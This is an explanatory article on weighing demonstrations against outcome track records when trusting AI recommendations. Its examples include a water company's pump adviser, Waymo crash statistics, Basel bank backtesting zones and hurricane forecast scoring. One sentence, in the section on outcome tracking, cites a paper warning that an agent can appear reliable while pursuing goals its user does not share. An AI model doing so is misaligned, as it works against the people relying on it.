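# Track records and demonstrations as evidence for trusting AI recommendations

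## Two kinds of evidence about a system that gives advice

Banks, hospitals, courts, weather services and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend actions. The person or organisation that receives a recommendation still makes the decision, and so must judge how far to rely on the system. They can use evidence from demonstrations, in which people watch the system perform, or from track records, which compare what it recommended with what later happened. These two kinds of evidence support different conclusions, and the strength of each can be measured with fairly simple statistics.

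A recommendation is any output used to advise a person or organisation on what to do or where to look. This includes alerts, as well as forecasts that somebody uses for that purpose. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) places recommendation at the low end of a scale of delegated authority, followed by reversible actions that a person approves and then actions that the system takes directly. The stakes of a recommendation can still be high, because people may follow bad advice as readily as good advice.

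Suppose a water company runs several thousand pumps. Every day, sensors raise alarms on some of them, and about half of those pumps will fail within a month if nobody services them. For each alarm, an AI adviser reads the sensor data and recommends either "service now" or "leave running". The right advice is "service now" if the pump would fail within a month without service, and "leave running" otherwise.

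The vendor may give a demonstration, running the adviser in the control room for the managers on alarms that someone has chosen or staged. Or the company may use outcome tracking, which means writing down every recommendation and, a month later, recording beside it the realised outcome (what happened to the pump, whether or not the engineers took the advice).

A company that needs evidence quickly can run a backtest, which means trying the adviser on last year's alarms, whose outcomes are already on file. "Backtest" can also mean scoring old recommendations that the adviser issued at the time and the company stored. The distinction matters because of leakage, which occurs when information from after the decision point reaches the system or its test. If the file on a March alarm contains a repair bill from April, an adviser that reads the file now can get the answer from the bill, while recommendations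 stored in March cannot have used it.

In a silent trial, the adviser runs on current alarms, but the engineers who make the decisions never see its output. Some hospitals run silent trials before they start using a tool. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) lists the method, which it calls shadow deployment, alongside pilots and A/B tests as a check before full rollout. An A/B test is the software industry's version of a randomised trial, in which chance decides which cases or which decision-makers get the system's advice. The water company could toss a coin for each alarm, show the engineers the advice only on heads, and compare how many pumps failed in the two groups.

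### What each kind of evidence can establish

A demonstration can show that a task is possible. If no program had ever distinguished a worn bearing from a faulty sensor, a single honest success would show that it can be done, but not how often the program succeeds. One of Zhu and Cai's rules for reading evidence about AI agents is that one completed run is good evidence of feasibility but provides little evidence about rare bad results. They point to τ-bench, a test built on customer-service tasks, where systems that sometimes completed a task were much less reliable when they had to complete it in every one of several repeated trials. They consider company previews good evidence that a product exists and of how its makers designed it, but such previews usually lack independent replication and a count of all attempts, including failures.

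By watching the system, the control-room staff can also learn things that a table of right and wrong answers doesn't show, such as whether the advice arrives before the morning shift leaves the depot, whether they understand it, and what they do when it contradicts an experienced colleague.

Demonstrations may be most useful for rare emergencies. A power cut that stops half the pumping stations might happen once in twenty years, but the company can stage one in an afternoon. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend this kind of targeted testing in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* because random testing seldom produces the most dangerous conditions. They say testers should deliberately inject errors, break tools and simulate bad weather, then check whether the system detects the trouble, contains it and recovers.

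The value of one such test depends on how differently a safe and an unsafe system would perform in it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. If an unsafe system fails a staged emergency 90% of the time and a safe one fails 10% of the time, the safe system is nine times as likely to pass (90% against 10%). If both kinds fail 90% of the time, passing is no evidence either way. These figures are illustrative, but a buyer can apply the same reasoning before a vendor's staged power cut by asking whether a poor product would fail it.

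Outcome tracking can show how often the adviser is right on ordinary cases if the log includes all of them. Pan and colleagues insist on the denominator here too, since nine bad recommendations in a year could be a terrible record out of fifty or an excellent one out of fifty thousand. The log won't show how the adviser handles the kind of power cut that happens once in twenty years until one occurs. A steady record is also not enough by itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

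### A good adviser, a poor one, and the same twenty answers

Suppose the company knows that the adviser is either good, and right 90% of the time, or poor, and right 80% of the time, and wants to find out which. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of any piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the adviser is good than if it is poor.

The company draws twenty alarms at random, and the adviser gets all twenty right. A good adviser does that with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%, and a poor one with probability 0.8²⁰, a little over 1%, so the result is about ten times as likely with a good adviser. A manager who began with even odds should now be about 91% sure that the adviser is good. A manager who began at 10% should now be about 54% sure.

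If the seller instead runs the adviser on thirty alarms beforehand and shows only twenty that it got right, the managers see the same flawless performance. But a good adviser will almost always get at least twenty of the thirty right, and a poor one will do so about 97% of the time. The ratio therefore falls to 1.03 to 1. The more attempts the seller can choose from, the closer it gets to 1 to 1, which is no evidence either way.

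The third possibility is a complete log of 200 cases, in which the system gave the right recommendation 180 times. The 20 mistakes make the log look less impressive, but it is by far the strongest evidence.

| Evidence | Probability if good (90%) | Probability if poor (80%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random cases, all right | 12% | 1.2% | 10 to 1 |
| 20 right answers that the seller picked from 30 attempts | over 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 to 1 |
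| 20 random cases, 18 right | 29% | 14% | 2 to 1 |
| Complete log of 200 cases, 180 right | 9.4% | 0.006% | 1,500 to 1 |

A good adviser averages 18 right out of 20, and the row for that score shows that it favors a good adviser over a poor one by only 2 to 1. The log contains ten such batches, and multiplying their ratios gives the large number.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the test is live. Twenty alarms that the company draws by lot and puts to the adviser in front of the whole board are worth 10 to 1, and so are twenty entries drawn by lot from a log. A log from which somebody has removed the embarrassing entries is no better than the seller's twenty. The one real advantage of live cases is that their outcomes cannot leak, because nobody knows them yet. Otherwise, how the cases are selected and how many there are matter more than whether they are live. A seller who wants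 to be believed can either let the buyer draw the cases or disclose every attempt.

The multiplication assumes that the cases are independent. If sixty of the 200 pumps came from one faulty batch, the log holds less information than 200 independent cases would. Pan and colleagues found a similar problem in Californian test records for self-driving cars from December 2017 to November 2019. They counted disengagements, when a car left autonomous mode, per mile and month. The counts for the robotaxi company Waymo varied about twice as much as independent events would. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly when they treated the events as independent, but once they allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from zero.

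### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Even if the log contains no serious failures, it gives an upper bound on how often they occur. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such runs, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence.

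Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting it to Hanley and restricting it to n above 30. At the time, surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. For the water company, 200 recommendations without a flood are consistent with a flood rate of up to 1.5%, and 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1%. These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower.

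Kaur turns the same calculation into a likelihood ratio and finds that a test with no failures gives good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones. Suppose an AI model produces no harmful answers in a test of 520 harmful requests, the size of a widely used set named AdvBench. That result favours a true rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but it favours a rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only 1.3 to 1.

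The best-known application is to self-driving cars, which act instead of advising. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The fleet would have to drive 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove safety before the cars went on sale.

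Waymo has since driven almost the first of those distances, 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own count and method, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. That is strong evidence about serious crashes but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2016 study's national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the whole distance, and the French technology site Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Kalra and Paddock's objection also still applies in another form, because Waymo earned this record by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence arrived after the decision to deploy the cars.

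A count of zero needs particular care when the expected count is small. Waymo (2026) reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. A typical human driver would have had about 1.2 over that distance, so a driver of ordinary skill would have none about 30% of the time by chance.

Some industries need failure rates far lower than these. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed twenty years of argument about aircraft equipment that must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They grant that fast computers can now simulate very long tests, but this leaves other doubts, for instance about whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They deny that one numerical limit holds for every system. When a requirement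 can't be shown to be met, they advise saying so and treating deployment as a decision about acceptable risk.

Track records and demonstrations are therefore both inadequate evidence of how a system will handle rare disasters. A log of ordinary cases probably won't contain one. A staged disaster shows how the system handles a simulated version of an emergency that someone anticipated, but it does not show how often that emergency occurs.

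*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to bound the probability that the next case will bring a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The idea comes from an older method for estimating how likely it is that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The new bound holds no matter when the tester decides to stop, which matters because people who check results as they go tend to stop when the results look good. On recorded sessions of AI coding agents, it was tighter than the older method's bound, even when that method made no allowance for repeated checking. But the tester must draw cases at random from expected use, or know how the sample differs from it. The bound also covers only the probability of a new kind of failure, not its severity, which could range from a misspelt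 pump number to a flooded town.

### Four questions to ask of a record

A track record can also mislead for reasons other than sample size and selection. Most of these can be found by asking four questions: whether anyone observes the outcome, whether the advice changes it, what the record is compared with, and whether the system that produced the record is the one now in use.

Even in a silent trial, the water company's engineers service pumps on their own judgement. When they service one that the adviser would have left running, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Statisticians use the term selective labels for cases like this, where a decision prevents an outcome from being observed. The same problem arises when a court detains someone, because nobody can see whether that person would have reoffended. The company might ask a mechanic whether the old bearing looked close to breaking.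 It would then use the mechanic's opinion as the ground truth, the answer against which it scores the adviser, though that score can differ from one based on actual failures.

Advice is harder to evaluate when people follow it. If the engineers service a pump on the adviser's recommendation and it keeps running, the service may have prevented a failure or been unnecessary, and the log looks the same in both cases. If the adviser were perfect and the engineers always followed it, no pump would ever fail, and every recommendation to service would look like a false alarm. The company needs to know the counterfactual, what would have happened had it acted differently, which nobody can observe directly. A silent trial reduces this difficulty because nobody acts on the advice. A randomised trial estimates the average effect of the advice from the difference in failures between the two groups, but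 not the effect on any single pump.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines usefulness as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the AI system, compared with what they could have done without it. The paper collects 28 deployments, in fields from education to law, where systems scored well on standard tests but had disappointing results in use. The cases are not a random sample, so they show how this gap can arise but not how common it is.

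They also don't specify whether to measure the change from what the person could do before using the system or from what the same person could do unaided now, and the answers may differ. Every record needs some such comparison. An adviser that is right 90% of the time does better than engineers who are right 80% of the time but worse than engineers who are right 95% of the time. The mix of cases matters too. If the company extended the adviser from pumps with an alarm to all its pumps, of which perhaps 2% fail in a given month, recommending "leave running" for every pump would be right 98% of the time.

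Comparing robotaxis fairly with human drivers takes work, because operators must report bumps that no ordinary driver would report to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of 736 such crashes. After that adjustment, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, and 81% fewer with injuries. In Austin, their rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Critics cited by Quartz (2026) had asked for more evaluation independent of the company, which this study partly provides. The institute could not calculate a rate for other operators because they are not required to disclose comparable mileage.

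Finally, a track record is evidence only about the system that produced it. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it consults change, and that engineers must then retest whatever the change affects. Zhu and Cai define the thing under test as the model, the software around it, the environment in which it works and the people who delegate to it. A new screen layout in the control room could therefore change the results even if the model stayed the same.

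Frequent improvements therefore keep each version's record short. Suppose the company handles ten alarms a day and the vendor replaces the model every three months. Each version then meets about 900 alarms, and even if it never fails, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about 1 in 300 by the time it is replaced. The company could run the new version on the old version's stored alarms to restore the sample size, but it would then have to check those files for leakage again.

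## Bank risk models: counting the days a forecast was wrong

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies use statistical models to estimate how much they could lose. The usual output is value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. If its one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is £10 million, the bank expects to lose more than £10 million on 1% of trading days, or two or three days a year. Supervisors let some banks use these models to calculate how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) they must hold against their trading. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital, so a bank can gain from a model that underestimates its risk.

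Bank risk models are unusually easy to check because each evening's forecast can be compared with the next day's profit or loss, about 250 times a year. Banks call this comparison a backtest, and it scores forecasts the model has already issued. Backtests of trading strategies usually try new rules on old prices, and strategies that pass them often fail later.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international rules. The method dates from the committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A day on which the loss exceeds the value-at-risk is an exception. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the past twelve months, and a high count raises its capital requirement. Under the current version, the committee's *Internal models approach*, a day also counts as an exception if the bank can't produce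 either the loss or the value-at-risk figure, so a bank can't improve its record by losing the data for a bad day.

### Actual results and an unchanged portfolio

Value-at-risk is an estimate for a fixed portfolio. The bank takes the positions it holds at the close of business and estimates how price changes could affect their value by the next day. But its traders will buy and sell during that day, which also affects the bank's profit or loss.

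Suppose the value-at-risk is £10 million and the market falls in the morning. The positions held overnight would have lost £12 million by the close, but the traders sell most of them early and the bank loses only £7 million. The actual result shows no exception, although the price move was larger than the estimate allowed for. On another day the overnight positions would have lost £6 million, but the traders buy more at lunchtime and the bank loses £11 million. Now the actual result shows an exception, although the estimate for the overnight portfolio was high enough.

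Banks therefore also calculate a hypothetical result by revaluing yesterday's closing positions at today's prices. This removes the effect of anything the bank did during the day, including its reactions to the market. The bank can calculate this result because it can see market prices whatever it chose to do. The calculation is only approximate if the bank's own sales are large enough to push prices down.

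The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that actual results are still useful because they can expose a model that a bank calculates correctly but that misses the real swings in its trading income. In 1996 the committee urged banks to develop tests against both actual and hypothetical results, and it now requires both. The bank counts the two kinds of exception separately and uses the larger total, so four actual and six hypothetical exceptions count as six. The current rules exclude fees and commissions from both results, since steady fee income could hide trading losses.

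Both results cover a single day. The Basle Committee chose one day because a large bank's portfolio changes so much over ten days that the comparison would mean little. The backtest therefore doesn't directly check the estimates of losses over longer periods, on which the capital requirement is based.

### Why there are three zones

Suppose that a model is accurate, so that each day has a 1% chance of an exception, and that the days are independent. The binomial distribution then gives the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days:

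P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probability of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The probabilities of one, two, three and four are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These five figures add to 89.2%, which leaves 10.8% for five or more. A supervisor who failed every model with five or more exceptions would fail about one accurate model in nine each year.

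Now suppose the model is poor and its value-at-risk covers only 98% of days. Putting 0.02 and 0.98 into the same formula gives a 43.9% chance of four exceptions or fewer, so nearly half of such models would pass.

Moving the pass mark reduces one error and increases the other. A supervisor who failed models at three exceptions would catch 88% of those with 98% coverage, but would also fail 46% of accurate ones. Failing them at seven would catch only 24% of the models with 98% coverage, but would fail just 1.4% of accurate ones. With 250 days of data, no single pass mark keeps both errors low, so the Basel Committee chose three zones instead. The multiplier in the table scales up the model's risk estimate to give the capital requirement.

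| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Probability if accurate (99%) | Probability if poor (98%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 2 to 1 for accurate |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 2.7 to 1 for poor |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 5 to 1 for poor |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 11 to 1 for poor |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 to 1 for poor |
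| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 44 to 1 for poor |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.025% | 3.0% | 120 to 1 for poor |

The last column is the likelihood ratio. Within the amber zone, each further exception roughly doubles the evidence against the model, because a poor model is twice as likely to produce an exception on any day. A green result is weak evidence that the model is good, about as strong as the water company's 18 right answers out of 20. Ten exceptions are strong evidence that the model is poor, but a model with 98% coverage produces that many in only 3% of years.

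In the amber zone, the 1996 framework required the bank to accept a higher multiplier unless it could show that its model was sound. The bank had to explain every exception, and it could backtest each trading unit separately to find the source of the problem. The Basle Committee wanted supervisors to distinguish bad luck from errors in running the model, such as an overseas office that reports its positions incorrectly or a computer that divides by 250 when it should divide by 225. Bad luck need not lead to a penalty, but serious errors in running the model could lead the supervisor to withdraw permission to use it. The current rule is firmer, since the supervisor "will impose" an increase in the amber zone. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or withdraws permission to use the model.

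The committee set the increases to roughly offset the model's error. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the loss that a bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss it exceeds on 2% of days, so a model with 98% coverage understates risk by about 12%. Such a model averages five exceptions a year, and five exceptions raise the multiplier by 13%.

This helps to explain how supervisors can accept a test that misses so many poor models. If they always apply the multipliers in the table, then on average over many years a bank whose model has 98% coverage will hold only about 4% less capital than a bank with an accurate model, compared with 12% less without the increases. For a model with 97% coverage, the gap shrinks from 19% to about 4%. The supervisor doesn't have to identify every poor model, because poor models lead to higher multipliers on average. But the multiplier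 stops at 2.00, so for much worse models the supervisor has to rely on the threat to withdraw permission.

### Large losses and quiet years

If the value-at-risk is £10 million, a loss of £10.1 million and a loss of £100 million each count as one exception. A bank with five small exceptions is therefore in the amber zone, while a bank with a single ruinous one stays in the green zone.

The Basle Committee replied in 1996 that supervisors could also consider the size of losses, and should worry more about those far above the estimate than those slightly above it. This helps a supervisor decide what to do about an amber result, but the bank with one ruinous loss stays in the green zone. The capital requirement now takes more account of size because it uses expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. But the backtest still checks only value-at-risk, so it provides little evidence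 of whether the bank has estimated those worst losses correctly.

A model can also pass because markets were calm. Suppose a bank fits its model to a quiet year, and then the typical daily price swing doubles. If results are normally distributed, losses will exceed the value-at-risk on about 12% of days instead of 1%. Until the bank updates the model, it can expect five exceptions in about two months, even though the previous year's record looked excellent. The backtest would reveal the problem fairly quickly, but only after the losses had begun. Because exceptions in a crisis tend to share a cause, ten of them may be much weaker evidence than the binomial table implies.

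The committee accepted both points. It wrote that no value-at-risk model is immune to such shifts, because all of them use past markets to estimate future risk. If a single upheaval causes ten exceptions, the supervisor may simply tell the bank to update its model quickly, though the committee wanted this leniency only in extraordinary circumstances. It also knew that the test often fails to separate good models from bad ones, but it preferred a clear, imperfect standard to one based purely on judgement or one without incentives. That is a good reason to count exceptions, but a green result in a quiet year is still not good evidence of how a model will perform in a crisis.

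A newer test partly addresses the problem by using every day of the year instead of only the worst few. For each trading desk, the bank calculates the day's profit or loss using the pricing and risk factors in its model, and compares this with the hypothetical result. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a desk is in the green zone if the rank correlation between the two series is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. A desk whose model leaves out an important source of risk may fail even in a year with no exceptions, provided that this risk moved prices at all. The test doesn't check the bank's predictions of how large future price swings will be.

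### Outcomes analysis in the United States

Other bank models can take far longer to test. It may be years before anyone can judge a model that predicts which borrowers will default on a five-year loan. American supervisors call any comparison of a model's outputs with what later happened "outcomes analysis."

The term was already in SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. The guidance asked banks to validate a model by examining whether its design made sense, monitoring it in use, and conducting outcomes analysis, including backtests on periods that the developers hadn't used to build it. The guidance also asked banks to review each model at least once a year.

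On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation and "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. If results keep falling outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The guidance has no equivalent of the Basel table, so each bank decides how much error is too much.

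The new guidance is looser in other ways. It lets banks vary how often they validate a model depending on the model, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management.

A bank that buys a model may never see the vendor's code, data or method. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still learn how the vendor designed the model, what data went into it and how well it has performed, and then do its own monitoring and outcomes analysis. If the bank has little access to the model's workings, its own record of the model's outcomes may be the best evidence it has.

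A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning credit score. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the change, said the agencies would soon publish a request for information on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

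That request does not seem to have been published. In June it was still a plan, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, though examiners had begun asking banks where they used AI in lending and sanctions screening and whether they could shut it off. The request is not in the list of the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) up to 13 November, so its questions are unknown. The FDIC has published a separate request that touches on AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation on how the agency examines banks' information technology.

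On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and creates no new requirements. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary, or whose behaviour changes when a vendor updates the model or someone rewrites its instructions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

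Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes a passage under which a bank may treat any activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. A log that recorded only whether each recommendation turned out well would miss these failures.

### When a bank may use a model

Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, but may start earlier if, for example, it has an urgent business need. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people affected, and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Mayer Brown reports that, for generative and agentic systems, the OCC suggests a tool approved for internal research may need another review before anyone uses it for decisions.

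The Basel rules are stricter about models that set trading capital. Before approval, a bank must give its supervisor a year of results from the backtest and from the newer test of profits and losses. After approval, each desk must keep qualifying. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions a year at the 99% level and about six at the 97.5% level. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or 30 at the 97.5% level, or falls into the red zone of the newer test, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the standardised approach, which regulators prescribe. To use its own model for that desk again, the bank must bring the desk back into the green zone and show twelve months of exceptions within the limits.

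## Hurricane forecasts: AI guidance scored storm by storm

Hurricane forecasts don't affect the storms they predict, whereas a bank's traders can change the result that its risk model tried to predict. Every year the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores its own forecasts and those of the computer models its forecasters consult. In 2025 it began using a model from Google DeepMind. At most lead times that season, the model predicted where storms would go more accurately than the NHC's own forecasters did.

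The NHC's main older models start from measurements of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern its motion, which takes a supercomputer. DeepMind's model learned patterns from past weather and can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute. Its output is a recommendation to the NHC's forecasters, who decide what to tell the public.

### How the NHC scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the NHC forecasts the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains how the NHC scores these forecasts. After the season, experts settle on a "best track" for each storm, which is their best estimate of its position and strength every six hours. Track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track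 position. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

Forecasts are scored against the best track, which is partly a matter of judgement. The experts who draw it smooth out brief wobbles, so it may lie five or ten miles from where a hurricane's eye was at a given moment. This hardly matters for a five-day forecast that misses by 160 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.15 ordinary miles), but it is a noticeable share of the error in a 12-hour forecast that misses by 20 nautical miles.

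Some storms are much harder to predict than others, so a model that made no forecasts for the hardest ones would look more accurate than it was. The NHC therefore compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, and leaves out any model that was available less than two-thirds of the time. It also scores only model output that its forecasters could have used in time. The American physics model's noon run finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the official forecast goes out, so the NHC uses the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position. If forecasters issue a special update between scheduled forecasts, the original forecast stays in the record.

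To allow for difficult seasons, the NHC also measures skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts uses facts such as the date and the storm's position and recent motion, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, its two-day forecasts missed by an average of 190.6 nautical miles and the official forecasts missed by 53.4, which gives the official forecasts a skill of 72%.

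Adjusting for difficulty can change whether a season's forecasts look better or worse than earlier ones. Official five-day intensity errors in the Atlantic were 50% larger in 2025 than in the previous five years. But the baseline's errors were 90% larger, which suggests that the storms were much harder to predict. Skill relative to the baseline therefore rose, from 32% to 46%. Cangialosi and colleagues consider the baselines suitable for judging a season but less useful for a single storm.

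### From past seasons to live storms

DeepMind trained its model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* dates the training storms to 1979–2018. The company then backtested the model on the cyclones of 2023 and 2024 and published the results in *Nature* in August 2026. On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

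The test storms came after the training storms, which reduces the risk of leakage. But the developers could look up how the test storms had ended, so they could have adjusted the model until it did well on them. Live forecasts remove this doubt because the outcome is not yet known. Google DeepMind (2025) put the model's predictions on a public website in June 2025. Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, told the news agency AFP that the center began using AI models in its operations later that month (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026).

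In 2025 the model produced 50 possible futures for each storm, and the NHC scored their average. The next section covers methods for scoring them as probabilities. The tables below come from the NHC's results. The physics column shows the physics model that turned out best at each lead time. Nobody could have known in advance which model that would be, so the comparison favours the physics models.

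**Average track error in 2025, in nautical miles**

| Lead time | Atlantic: DeepMind | Official | Best physics | Forecasts | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Official | Best physics | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 19.6 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 193 | 18.3 | 18.0 | 19.1 | 180 |
| 24 hours | 26.4 | 31.1 | 37.8 | 170 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 30.0 | 157 |
| 36 hours | 34.8 | 41.9 | 53.0 | 155 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 40.4 | 135 |
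| 48 hours | 41.4 | 49.2 | 65.2 | 135 | 38.7 | 41.1 | 51.4 | 116 |
| 60 hours | 50.8 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 117 | 42.0 | 46.7 | 60.2 | 99 |
| 72 hours | 66.5 | 81.4 | 100.4 | 103 | 45.3 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 87 |
| 96 hours | 111.7 | 113.9 | 126.2 | 78 | 56.7 | 77.8 | 99.8 | 66 |
| 120 hours | 173.1 | 168.5 | 174.5 | 59 | 87.3 | 111.9 | 136.1 | 49 |

DeepMind's model had a smaller track error than the best physics model in all 16 comparisons, and smaller than the official National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecast in 13. Cangialosi and colleagues write that it "slightly outperformed" the NHC in the Atlantic up to three days ahead. "Slightly" is fair for the three-day skill scores, which were 77% for the model and 72% for the NHC, but the model's average error at three days was 18% smaller than the NHC's.

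**Average intensity error in 2025, in knots**

| Lead time | Atlantic: DeepMind | Official | Best physics | Forecasts | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Official | Best physics | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 7.1 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 195 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 180 |
| 24 hours | 9.4 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 174 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 157 |
| 36 hours | 11.2 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 156 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 135 |
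| 48 hours | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.5 | 137 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 116 |
| 60 hours | 13.5 | 14.1 | 16.3 | 119 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 12.6 | 99 |
| 72 hours | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 104 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 87 |
| 96 hours | 17.3 | 17.2 | 19.1 | 78 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 13.1 | 66 |
| 120 hours | 21.9 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 59 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 12.0 | 49 |

The model's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official forecasts in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, they were less accurate than the official forecasts at every lead time, and some physics models also did better than the model from 60 hours onward.

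The live results roughly match Google DeepMind's own figures. The company reports a three-day track error of around 100 kilometres for 2023 to 2025, and the NHC's results average about 105 across the two oceans. For intensity error, the company reports about 11 knots and the NHC's results average about 14. The figures cover different sets of storms, and the 2025 Atlantic season was unusually hard to forecast.

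The official forecasters could see the model's output as they worked, however, so the tables can't show how well they would have done without it. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm (the strongest class), is an example. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts of any model, about as good as the official ones or slightly better. For intensity, the official forecasts beat every model up to four days ahead. But the forecasters said the model had made them more confident that Melissa would strengthen quickly (Freedman 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*), so some of the credit for the official forecast may belong to the model. A silent trial would have separated the model's contribution from the forecasters' own skill, but the NHC would have had to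 keep useful guidance from its forecasters during dangerous storms.

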